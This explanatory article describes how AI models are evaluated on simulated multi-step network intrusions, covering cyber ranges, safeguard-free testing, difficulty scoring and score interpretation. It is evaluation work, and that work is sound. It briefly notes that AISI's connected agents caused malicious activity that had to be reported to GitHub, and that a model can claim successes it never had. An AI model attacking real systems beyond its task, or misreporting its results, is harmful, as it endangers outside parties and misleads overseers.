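# Multi-step cyber-attack evaluations of AI models and what rising scores on them show

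## What is a multi-step cyber-attack evaluation?

A multi-step cyber-attack evaluation is a test in which an AI model attacks a simulated computer network by completing a long series of connected steps without human help. The tester gives the model a goal, such as taking control of the machines in a company's research department, along with a computer to start from and a limit on how much work it may do. The tester then records whether the model reached the goal and, if not, how far it got. Governments and AI developers use the results to judge how dangerous a model could be if someone used it to break into real networks.

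### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a sequence of stages. For example, an attacker might want to copy product designs from Brackwell Pumps, a fictional manufacturer with sixty employees, a public website, an office network and a server that holds the designs.

The attacker begins by collecting information about the target (reconnaissance). They find the names of the sales staff on the website, learn from a job advertisement which software the IT department runs, and scan for services that can be reached from the internet. Next, the attacker gains a first foothold (initial access), either by obtaining a sales clerk's password or through a service that nobody has updated. The clerk's account opens only the sales folders, so the attacker looks for a mistake in the setup that will give wider rights, ideally an administrator's (privilege escalation). With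 those rights, the attacker moves from the clerk's laptop to other machines (lateral movement), learning at each one what else the network contains, until one of them leads to the design server. The goal is to copy the designs out of the company, though a different attacker might have wanted to encrypt the files for ransom or stop the production line.

Published models of intrusion divide the same sequence in different ways. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses four stages in *Common cyber attacks* (2016): survey, delivery, breach and "affect". The last covers most of what the intruder does once inside. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK, with fourteen categories, from reconnaissance to impact. Some of these, such as keeping access over time (persistence) and hiding from security tools (defence evasion),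 are not separate steps in the Brackwell story.

In all of these models the steps depend on one another. The attacker at Brackwell cannot reach the design server without the wider rights, and cannot look for those rights without the foothold. An attack chain is this sequence of dependent steps from the first foothold to the attacker's goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has described a real one that an AI model found for less than £150. A faulty setting let an ordinary user of a computing system reach other users' data, but the user needed five separate steps to do so. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

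### The basic terms

A language model on its own only generates text. It becomes an agent when it repeatedly runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next, until it reaches the goal or runs out of budget. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its tools, instructions and memory of earlier actions. Inspect, a testing framework that AISI released as open source in April 2024, provides scaffold components such as tool use and multi-turn dialogue. A score always measures a model together with its scaffold. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI pointed out that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could raise the results on its newest test.

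Models read and write text in tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens that a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* set the budget at 2.5 million tokens for an attempt at a short task and 100 million for an attempt at a whole simulated network. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which the US developer Anthropic released in February 2026.

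A narrow task is a short test of one skill, such as finding one flaw in one program. AISI used 70 of these in the same comparison and graded them by the experience a person would need. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background who knows little about security, and the hardest 8 require ten years or more in the field. Many narrow tasks are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), self-contained hacking puzzles of a kind used in competitions between human hackers. The designers hide a string of characters, the flag, behind a weakness in a system, and whoever recovers it solves the puzzle.

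A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people can practise or test attacks safely. Ranges are older than AI testing. *Cyber Ranges*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes them as simulations of an organisation's network, tools and applications, used by students, security staff and law enforcement, among others. For AI tests, AISI has experts build a network of machines and services, with weaknesses arranged into an attack chain.

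Some evaluations fall between a single puzzle and a full network. Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security work, distinguishes three levels in *CyScenarioBench*, its working draft on the benchmark of the same name. A task exercises a single skill. A path is one branch of an attack with several steps in sequence, and a campaign is a full simulated attack with more than one possible route and obstacles along the way. Multi-step evaluations test models on paths or campaigns.

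Even a campaign may leave out part of an intrusion. The ranges in AISI's comparison start with the attacker already having access to the network. At Brackwell Pumps, the tester would give the model a computer on the office network, so the model would never have to obtain the clerk's password. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that readers of news about a high score can easily miss the difference between breaking into a network and being given a starting point inside it.

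### From chat questions to cyber ranges

AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and has had to replace its tests as models became too capable for them. It started with questions in a chat, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), and then to simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, April 2026).

In a chat test, the model only answers questions. For example, a tester might ask how a certain type of software flaw arises, and an expert would grade the answer for accuracy. But a model can describe a flaw correctly and still fail to find or use one on a live machine. CTFs partly test this ability, because a model gets the flag only if its attack works. According to AISI, the best models of 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Results from 2023 and 2024 mark the start of the rise in scores and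 are not a guide to what current models can do.

In April 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises for training, set teams of AI agents against human teams in a CTF competition. The agents solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as the human teams, but fell far behind on the final challenges, which required several steps. These figures, in Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), accompanied the launch of Hack The Box's own range for AI agents, so they are a vendor's figures and deserve some caution. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

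AISI began building ranges because it reasoned that even an expert-level CTF tests skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Testers kept using narrow tasks alongside the ranges, partly to calculate time horizons, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) explains. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

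The newest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike "The Last Ones", it has no planted route, a path to the goal that the designers deliberately built into the network, and its security controls are stronger. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

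### Who runs the tests

AISI was founded in 2023 and often receives models before their public launch, which makes it the main governmental source of range results. The US security company SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped review the design of its defences.

Irregular tests models in cooperation with their developers. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it worked with OpenAI and used three sets of tests: 22 short challenges, 10 long scenarios from CyScenarioBench, and 226 challenges against current commercial and open-source products in which nobody had planted a weakness. Irregular keeps the CyScenarioBench scenarios private so that they don't appear in any model's training data, but this also means outsiders cannot inspect the scenarios or repeat the test.

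AI developers also run their own evaluations. When preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI combined public and private automated benchmarks with expert assessments. Its internal rules define a "Critical" level of cyber risk, which a model can reach by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when a person has supplied only the goal. A multi-step evaluation is the natural way to test for this ability, since no set of separate puzzles could establish it.

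The research paper *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes both standalone puzzles and cyber ranges. It uses the ranges to test whether an agent can coordinate reconnaissance, exploitation and movement between connected systems.

Outside testers usually depend on the developer for early access to a closed model, which the public can use only through the developer's own service. They depend on the developer even more for a version without its safeguards. An outside evaluation can therefore be independent in its design and scoring but still depend on the developer's willingness to give access.

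### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers try to prevent misuse of their public models by training them to decline harmful requests, running classifiers (automatic filters) on what users ask and what the model replies, monitoring accounts, and banning people who break the rules. These safeguards might make a capable model refuse to start on a cyber range, or stop it halfway. The tester would then record a failure without learning whether the model could have done the work. Testers usually switch the safeguards off so that they measure only the model's ability. AISI did this for Zero Energy and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment.

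A score from such a test thus estimates what the model can do when nothing makes it refuse. It overstates what an ordinary customer could get from the public product, and it does not measure how well the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker, which requires a separate test.

Scores measured without safeguards still matter because some people will use capable models that way. This is mainly because of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Once such a model is public, its users can permanently remove the safeguards. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, refusals hardly affected the tests. The two performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap persists, a closed model's score without safeguards today shows roughly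 how capable a model anyone will be able to run within a year. AISI cautioned that the gap may not persist, because it could not predict from its comparison whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

The model's safeguards are also distinct from the defences of the network under attack. Zero Energy ran without either the safeguards or a human security team, and news reports tend to mention the two omissions together. Restoring the safeguards would change what a user can get the model to attempt, while adding active defenders (people or automated systems that detect an intrusion and respond while it is under way) would change how often those attempts succeed.

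### The central question

The institutions closest to the tests are guarded about whether a rising score means that AI systems can carry out serious attacks in the world, or soon will. AISI called its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reported, meaning that the two models can probably do more than the test recorded. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the same result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He added that many live company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh's warning is compatible with AISI's statement, which is about what the models can do under test conditions.

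Irregular drew a somewhat stronger conclusion from its tests against real products, which was that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real-world systems, although the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports one argument sceptics make from real-world events, which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its release led to no cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence against the view that disaster follows directly from a high score. It is weaker evidence about the model's ability, because the absence of a catastrophe could mean that the model can't carry out serious attacks, that its safeguards held, or that capable attackers had not yet used it.

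## How is a test network built, run and scored?

Designers of a cyber range first choose an attack to imitate. They then choose a network, a starting point, a goal and a way of measuring progress that suit that attack. AISI's "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, illustrates most of these choices.

### The threat scenario and the network

Building a test network begins with a threat scenario, which describes the attacker, the kind of organisation under attack and what the attacker wants from it. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on AISI's early ranges, Ghanem (2025) explained why puzzles made for human competitions fit such scenarios badly. Most run only on Linux servers, while a test of a corporate attack also needs Windows machines. Their networks are usually flat, meaning every machine can reach every other, so an agent can learn most of what there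 is to know about the network from a single scan. The puzzles rarely contain false leads, and players publish their solutions, which can end up in a model's training data.

"The Last Ones" has about 20 hosts (computers) across four subnets, according to AISI. A subnet is a section of a network that designers can separate from the rest. At Brackwell Pumps, the sales laptops might be in one subnet and the design server in another, with a firewall blocking direct connections between them. To reach the design server, an agent on a sales laptop would first have to find and take over a machine that both subnets can reach.

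SpecterOps, which helped AISI build its ranges, says on a sales page titled *Cyber Ranges for AI* that the ranges it sells have at least one known route to the goal, but an agent does not have to follow it.

AISI runs its ranges on powerful physical servers. Each server hosts many virtual machines, which are complete simulated computers with their own operating systems. Ghanem explained that AISI considered containers, the lighter technology behind most CTFs, but they would have made it hard to include Windows or realistic security monitoring. Virtual machines also let the designers install outdated, vulnerable software without endangering a real network.

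The contents of the machines have to fit together too. For example, a document on one machine might describe how another part of the network works, and the agent should be able to use that clue several steps later. Ghanem thought that ranges assembled automatically from a stock of weaknesses tend to lack this coherence. He also suspected that good ranges are scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

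"The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

### The starting position and the goal

The attack in "The Last Ones" starts after initial access. Ghanem said that AISI assumes access because attackers have many ways to get in, and AISI was more interested in what an agent could do afterwards.

A mistake in the starting position can change what a range measures. In Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had planned, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur reports that AISI will test the next version from one position outside the network and one inside.

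The goal has to be one that testers can check reliably. In a CTF, a program compares the agent's answer with the flag. A range can instead check for an effect, such as whether stolen data has left the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the goal of "The Last Ones" as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI describes the same chain as ending in full network takeover, and The Decoder, a technology news site, gives that label to the last milestone on AISI's chart. Both descriptions could be accurate if the agent needs control of the network to reach the database. But copying one database is a different achievement from controlling a whole network, and two ranges with the same number of steps may differ in which they require.

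### Instructions, tools and budget

AISI instructed Mythos Preview to attack the range, so the result doesn't show whether the model would attack a network on its own initiative.

Testers also decide how much to tell the agent. In Zero Energy, AISI gave the models only the objective. Naming the first machine to attack would have made the test easier by removing part of the reconnaissance.

In "The Last Ones", the agent works in a simple loop called ReAct, reasoning in writing before each command. It has Kali Linux, an operating system with security-testing programs already installed, and some additional cyber tools. A long attempt produces far more text than a model can process at once, so the scaffold condenses the earlier history, which is called compaction. If the condensed history left out a password that the agent found hours earlier, the agent might have to find it again.

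AISI limits each attempt by tokens, while other testers limit the number of turns, the running time or the cost. How a tester divides the budget also affects the result. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use the same total as one attempt of 100 million. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million, so all ten shorter attempts would have failed.

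### The number of attempts and internet access

The same model can succeed in one attempt and fail in the next, because its output is partly random and an early choice can change what it does later. Testers therefore repeat the test, but even ten attempts can miss a rare success. If a model has a 10% chance of finishing a range on each attempt, it will fail all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and the testers will record a completion rate of zero.

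In its April 2026 comparison, AISI ran the newest models ten times each with the full 100 million tokens. For several older models, it averaged results over 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but over only five beyond that point, where completions become possible.

Testers must also decide whether to connect the range to the internet. A connected agent can look up documentation and download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI used to allow internet access by default in its cyber tests, to measure the most a model could do. But a connected agent's actions can affect people outside the test. During one evaluation, AISI had to notify the software platform GitHub of malicious activity by AISI's agents. AISI ran the later Zero Energy tests without internet access. Scores from connected and disconnected tests are not strictly comparable, because a disconnected agent has to rely on what the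 model already knows and what it finds inside the range.

### Cooling Tower, the industrial range

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security. The range combines ordinary office computing (IT) with operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that run physical machinery.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in some attempts but never finished "Cooling Tower", which has less than a quarter as many steps. The number of steps is evidently a poor guide to which of two ranges is harder. AISI also warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the IT part of "Cooling Tower" and never reached the steps that would have tested its industrial skills.

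The US consultancy Booz Allen tested models on real equipment. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the company imitated a manufacturing plant by connecting hundreds of devices, including industrial controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, in an isolated laboratory. It told the models only the boundaries of the subnets and set eight separate objectives. The models had to stop and wait for a person's approval before taking any action with a physical effect.

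Separate objectives avoid the problem AISI had with "Cooling Tower", because a failure on one need not prevent the model from trying the others. The human approvals mean that the models did not work entirely alone, but the delay is a sensible precaution when an agent can move a robotic arm. Real equipment makes the test more realistic but is much harder to copy and reset than virtual machines.

### How CyScenarioBench represents branching attacks

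A numbered list of steps suits an attack with one main route. In CyScenarioBench, Irregular instead uses attack trees, diagrams that show several ways to reach a goal. Each point in the tree represents a step and lists what the attacker must already have, which skills the step requires and what must be true of the network.

An attack tree for Brackwell Pumps might have the theft of the product designs at the top and two branches below it. On the first branch, the attacker uses a foothold on an office machine and misconfigured user rights to take over an administrator's account and open the design server. On the second branch, the attacker uses the backup operator's password to copy the designs from a backup server. The tree can also include a constraint, such as the administrator's account locking after three wrong passwords. An agent that triggers the lock can no longer use the first branch,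 and can succeed only if it notices this and switches to the backup server.

Testers can use the tree to record why an attempt failed as well as where it stopped. Irregular looks for errors such as choosing the wrong branch, persisting with a plan that cannot work, losing track of earlier information, and being wrong about the state of the network. An agent in the Brackwell case might make the last error by continuing as though it still had the administrator's account after the lock.

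To create a scenario, Irregular's staff study a real incident and identify the attacker's decisions and the conditions that constrained them. They turn these into an attack tree and build a new environment around it, so that a model cannot succeed by remembering the original incident. Some environments contain simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them and vary in how careful they are about security. In others, the agent has to find login details in a recording of a meeting. Irregular also includes monitoring tools that react to the agent's actions, which "The Last Ones" lacks.

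Irregular acknowledges that simulated networks and employees can't fully reproduce real ones. It also says it measures only roughly how errors build up over a long attempt. This makes failures harder to diagnose, and diagnosing them is one of the main advantages of using a tree.

### Scoring the difficulty of a whole operation

Two ranges with ten steps each can differ greatly in difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a method for estimating a scenario's difficulty before any model attempts it. The resulting difficulty score is separate from the completion rate, which measures a model's performance.

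SOLVE+ extends an older system, SOLVE, which covered only finding software flaws (vulnerability research) and writing programs that use them (exploit development). The new version adds four more capabilities:

- gathering information about the target
- avoiding detection, which Irregular calls operational security
- deceiving people, known as social engineering
- planning and coordinating the operation, or orchestration

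The designers divide the scenario into steps and rate each step for every capability except orchestration, which they rate once for the whole scenario. To make the ratings more consistent, Irregular breaks the six capabilities into 21 smaller ones, each with a table of descriptions. One of the tables for information gathering covers how widely the attacker has to search. A step gets 0 if the tester supplies the exact machine and service to attack, and 7 if each discovery reveals new areas that the attacker must explore. A second person at Irregular reviews the ratings before the company uses the test.

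The capability ratings for a step, c₁ to c₅, then combine into one score:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses the exponential. Irregular uses exponentials because it treats each extra point as multiplying the difficulty. The hardest capability therefore largely determines the score. If a step rates 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for avoiding detection and zero for the other three capabilities, its score is 3.2, whereas addition would give 4.9. Subtracting 4 ensures that a step with five ratings of zero also scores zero.

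The same formula combines the steps into a score for the scenario, and the number it subtracts is always one less than the number of steps. The designers then add one fifth of the orchestration rating, which adds at most two points. Scenarios that score below 4 are classed as easy, 4 to 6.9 as medium, 7 to 8.9 as hard, and 9 or above as expert level.

Irregular applied the method to a ten-step operation that MITRE had built from the known practices of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, moving to a second machine with stolen credentials, scored 3.4, so every step was easy on its own. The whole operation scored 5.4, which is medium. Its orchestration rating of 4.2 accounts for about 0.8 of the two-point difference, and the combined weight of the other nine steps for the remaining 1.2.

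The total depends partly on how finely the designers divide the operation. Ten steps that each score 3.0 give a total of 5.3 before orchestration is counted, and merging some of them without changing the ratings would lower the total. Irregular calls the scenario score coarse because very different sets of skills can produce the same total, and it also publishes the score for each step. The published scoring method is version 0.5, and the weight it gives orchestration is only Irregular's current best estimate.

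### Four ways to score the model

The completion rate is the share of attempts that reach the final goal. It is the measure closest to what an attacker wants, but it can't distinguish between weaker models. Before April 2026, every model AISI had tested on "The Last Ones" had a completion rate of zero, however far it got.

The average number of steps completed gives credit for partial progress. A model that usually reaches step 16 scores higher than one that usually reaches step 5, even if neither finishes. But the average weights all steps equally and can hide large differences between attempts.

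Milestones mark the more important points in the chain. AISI groups the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" into nine milestones, with the last at step 32. Counting milestones reduces the effect of small steps that the designers could have merged, but it misses progress between milestones. In its index, Booz Allen similarly counts the stages of an attack that a model completes. It uses network traffic and machine logs and ignores the model's own claims, which is useful because a model can report a success it never had.

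Testers can account for the token budget by plotting the share of attempts that had succeeded by each number of tokens spent. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score understates what the model could do with more tokens. A long flat stretch suggests that extra tokens would help little.

### Two models with almost the same average

Suppose a tester runs two models ten times each on a 32-step range. Model A finishes three attempts and stops at step 18 in the other seven. Its average is (3 × 32 + 7 × 18) ÷ 10, or 22.2 steps. Model B stops at step 22 every time, so its average is 22.

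| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 22.2 | 22 |
| Completion rate | 30% | 0% |
| Steps completed in a typical (median) attempt | 18 | 22 |
| Attempts that reach a milestone at step 20 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The two models have similar average scores, but only Model A has completed the entire attack. If its true completion rate is 30%, an attacker who tried five times would have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Model B is more consistent and gets further in a typical attempt, but its results don't show that it could reach the goal.

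The models also seem to have different weaknesses. Model A sometimes got past step 18, and each time it completed the rest of the chain, so more attempts would probably produce more completions. Model B never got past step 22, so repeating the test is unlikely to help. A slight improvement to the model, a new tool or a hint from a person might get it further, but the ten attempts don't show whether it would then stop again at step 24 or continue to step 32.

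Model A's figures are close to real ones. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones" and averaged 22 steps, so its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. AISI's charts show such differences by shading the range between the best and worst attempts. The shading for Model A would eventually stretch from step 18 to step 32, while Model B would end with no visible spread.

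The results also depend on the token budget. Suppose Model A's three successes came after 40, 60 and 95 million tokens, its failed attempts used the whole budget, and 100 million tokens cost $85, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows what the tester would have found with smaller budgets.

| Budget per attempt | Successes in ten attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
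| 30 million tokens | 0 | $255 | none to calculate |
| 50 million tokens | 1 | $417 | $417 |
| 75 million tokens | 2 | $595 | $298 |
| 100 million tokens | 3 | $761 | $254 |

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* recommends calculating it at several budgets. As the budget grows, cost per success normally falls at first because more attempts have time to succeed, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Model A's figure is still falling at 100 million tokens, so the tester should try a larger budget before treating 30% as the model's limit. Model B's figure is undefined at all of these budgets because it had no successes.

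### Why one step is not worth another

Some steps are harder than others. In Irregular's APT29 example, moving to a second machine scored 3.4 for difficulty, while collecting data there scored 0.8. An average that counts each as one step gives the model the same credit for both.

Dependence between steps also makes the step count an uneven measure of skill. A model that fails at step 5 of a strict chain never gets to try the other 27, although it might have managed many of them. One difficult step can also make the next few easy. An administrator's password at Brackwell Pumps might open several machines at once, and the model's step count would rise quickly without any new skill. A model that improves just enough to pass one obstacle can therefore raise its score by many steps.

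Alternative routes also complicate scoring. If the designers numbered the steps along one route, an agent that finds a shortcut may reach the goal without completing every step, and an agent that gets halfway along an unexpected route may receive little credit. Testers can reduce the problem by checking for results, such as control of a particular machine, regardless of how the agent obtained them.

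Even a clear stopping point can be hard to explain. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the progress curves whether such a model lacks the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. To find out, testers have to read the records of the attempts. Ghanem described using automatic graders for this, since there may be thousands of records.

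### Where estimates of human time come from

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of "The Last Ones". Estimates like this can help compare tests whose steps are unequal. The average here is just under 40 minutes per step, but it doesn't show which steps take minutes and which take hours.

Public CTFs already have human times because the competitions record how quickly people solved each puzzle. For a private test, someone has to recruit and time experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI did this for over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Those estimates could be too high or too low, and even a measured time depends on who took the test. AISI has only a few measured times for its six longest narrow tasks, which take eight hours or more. Timing people on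 these tasks is expensive, and timing them on a 20-hour range would cost more.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but have little trouble with others that people find hard. The 20-hour estimate therefore roughly indicates how much expert work the range contains, but it is less reliable for predicting which models will finish or for ranking two ranges with similar estimates.

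## Why are long attack chains considered more informative than short tests?

A short test shows whether a model can do one part of an attack that someone else has already isolated. A real attacker also has to find the parts, put them in order and carry what they learn from one to the next. Testers build long attack chains to measure whether a model can do this as well.

### What a short test leaves out

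A tester could split the attack on Brackwell Pumps into four puzzles: find the outdated service, take over the sales clerk's account, gain an administrator's rights, and copy a file from the design server. Each puzzle would start the model at the right machine, and the model could assume that the machine had a weakness because the puzzle must have a solution. In the complete attack, the model might face thirty machines, most of which are no use to the attack. It has to choose what to try first and when to give up, which requires planning.

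The complete attack also requires memory. The model might read about a backup account in the clerk's mailbox several hours before it discovers the backup server where that account is useful.

Mistakes matter more in a network than in a puzzle, where a failed attempt takes a few minutes and the next one starts afresh. In a network, a mistake can lock an account or crash a service, and the model has to detect the problem and find another way. Each step also has to give the model the access it needs for the next one. A flaw that only lets it read files doesn't help if the next step requires it to run commands.

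Irregular says that models often do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. The failures alone don't support that conclusion, because a test that misses them makes a model look more capable than it is. Single-task tests would underestimate the risk only if models did better on whole attacks than their scores on the parts suggest, for example because they can retry failed steps.

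### The arithmetic of 32 steps

Suppose a model has the same probability of completing each step of a chain, and its success at one step has no effect on the others. Its chance of completing a 32-step chain is that probability raised to the 32nd power. A model that is 95% reliable at each step completes the chain about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19), while one that is 99% reliable completes it about 72% of the time.

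But an agent doesn't have to stop at its first failure. If it can retry each step once, with the same chance of success, it fails a step only when both tries fail. At 95% reliability, this happens once in 400 steps (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), and the chance of completing the 32-step chain rises to about 92% (0.9975³²).

| Reliability per step | Chain completed, no retries | Chain completed, one retry per step |
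|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

A model that is 90% reliable and gets one retry does as well as a model that is 99% reliable and gets none. Noticing a failure and recovering from it can therefore help as much as failing a tenth as often.

A long chain also magnifies small differences in reliability. Two models that succeed at 96% and 98% of steps would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but without retries they would complete the chain 27% and 52% of the time.

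But if the steps really were independent, a tester could measure each one separately and multiply the success rates. The long test would then only make differences between models easier to see. Long chains provide new information only to the extent that their results differ from that product.

### Why the steps are not independent

Retries are the weakest part of the calculation. One model might fail one try in twenty at random, while another always succeeds at nineteen kinds of step and never at the twentieth. Both would score 95% on a short test that covered all twenty kinds equally. Retries would help the first model greatly, but the second could never finish a chain that included the twentieth kind of step, however often it tried.

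An early error can also make later steps harder. If the model acts as though it controls a machine when it doesn't, the steps that follow are likely to fail. A failed attempt may rule out a second one, as with the locked administrator's account at Brackwell.

Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. One password may open several machines, and an attacker with a second route to the goal may still succeed if the first fails. If two separate routes each had a 19% chance of success, an agent that could try both would succeed about 35% of the time. The simple formula could therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance of success, depending on the network and the model.

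### Single tasks and long scenarios compared

Irregular gave the same models both kinds of test. Its short tests include a set on network attacks, covering skills such as mapping a network and dealing with firewalls, and a set on finding and exploiting software flaws. Its long scenarios are those of CyScenarioBench. Irregular reported these average success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
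|---|---|---|
| Network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives an earlier set of results for the model of 98%, 91% and 28%, so differences of a few percentage points mean little here.

Ordinary failures that add up over many steps could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's results. A model that is 90% reliable at each step and never retries would complete a twelve-step chain about 28% of the time. This doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's results. With its perfect scores on the two short sets, Astra should complete a chain of any length, but it failed in 41% of its attempts at the scenarios. The cause must be something the short sets don't measure, which could be planning, memory, harder steps in the scenarios, or other skills such as avoiding detection.

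GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. If Irregular weighted all the scenarios equally, the model succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts at those nine, so its main weakness there was consistency. In the earlier results, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved 4 of the 11 scenarios, and by the same calculation it succeeded in only about 44% of its attempts at the other seven.

The long scenarios also left more room to measure improvement. GPT-6 Astra could not score above 100% on the two short sets, but its average on the scenarios was more than twice its predecessor's. Short public tests have the same limit. According to Irregular, the best models' scores on Cybench, a widely used set of CTFs, rose from single digits to almost 100% in about two years.

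Older models showed a similar gap. In 2025, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* reported that models succeeded about 70% of the time on security knowledge questions but only 20–40% of the time in contests where agents had to attack and defend systems over several steps.

### RangeBench and the effect of depth

Irregular's comparison can't show that length itself lowers the scores, because the short and long tests contain different problems. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled test that measures success at three depths within the same attempt.

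RangeFactory automatically builds cyber ranges from publicly known software flaws. AI agents first attack each flaw separately and record what access an attacker needs to exploit it and what access the attacker gains. RangeFactory then joins flaws into chains in which exploiting each one gives enough access to exploit the next. An agent with instructions for the individual attacks then tries the whole chain, and RangeFactory keeps the range only if the agent succeeds. Of 1,840 candidate ranges, 1,148 passed.

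Work by Jiang and colleagues gives some evidence that an attack is more than a collection of separate tasks. When they combined flaws at random, only 4% of the combinations worked from start to finish, although an agent had already exploited each flaw separately. Matching the access and checking the known technical requirements raised the share to 60%.

The RangeBench benchmark has 1,148 ranges, made by placing each of 287 different attack chains in networks of four sizes. Every chain has three vulnerable machines, and the model must take over the first to reach the second and the second to reach the third. Each machine holds an objective, so the tester can see how far the model got.

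Jiang and colleagues tested four models, allowing one hour and 300 turns per attempt. In the main comparison, they told the models which services to attack, which known flaws those services had, and any login details needed. The last column below shows the expected result if the three machines were independent and equally difficult.

| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Expected for all three |
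|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 40.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 8.7% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that, depending on the model, between 24.5% and 47% of the attempts that took the first machine did not complete the chain. Some attempts will fail at each stage of any chain, however, and fewer failed here than the simple formula predicts. Kimi-K3 took the first machine in 74% of its attempts, then moved from the first to the second, and from the second to the third, about 87% of the time each.

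Models may have done better than the formula predicted for several reasons. Models that refused the task or gave up early would usually have failed at the first machine, and Jiang and colleagues counted those attempts as failures. The attempts that got further may have been in easier networks, or the first machine may have been harder on average than the others. Whatever the reason, a model's success on the first machine was a poor basis for calculating its success on the whole chain. Three machines are also too few to show whether models would keep doing better than the formula over 32 steps, where they have more to remember.

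### The effect of information and network size

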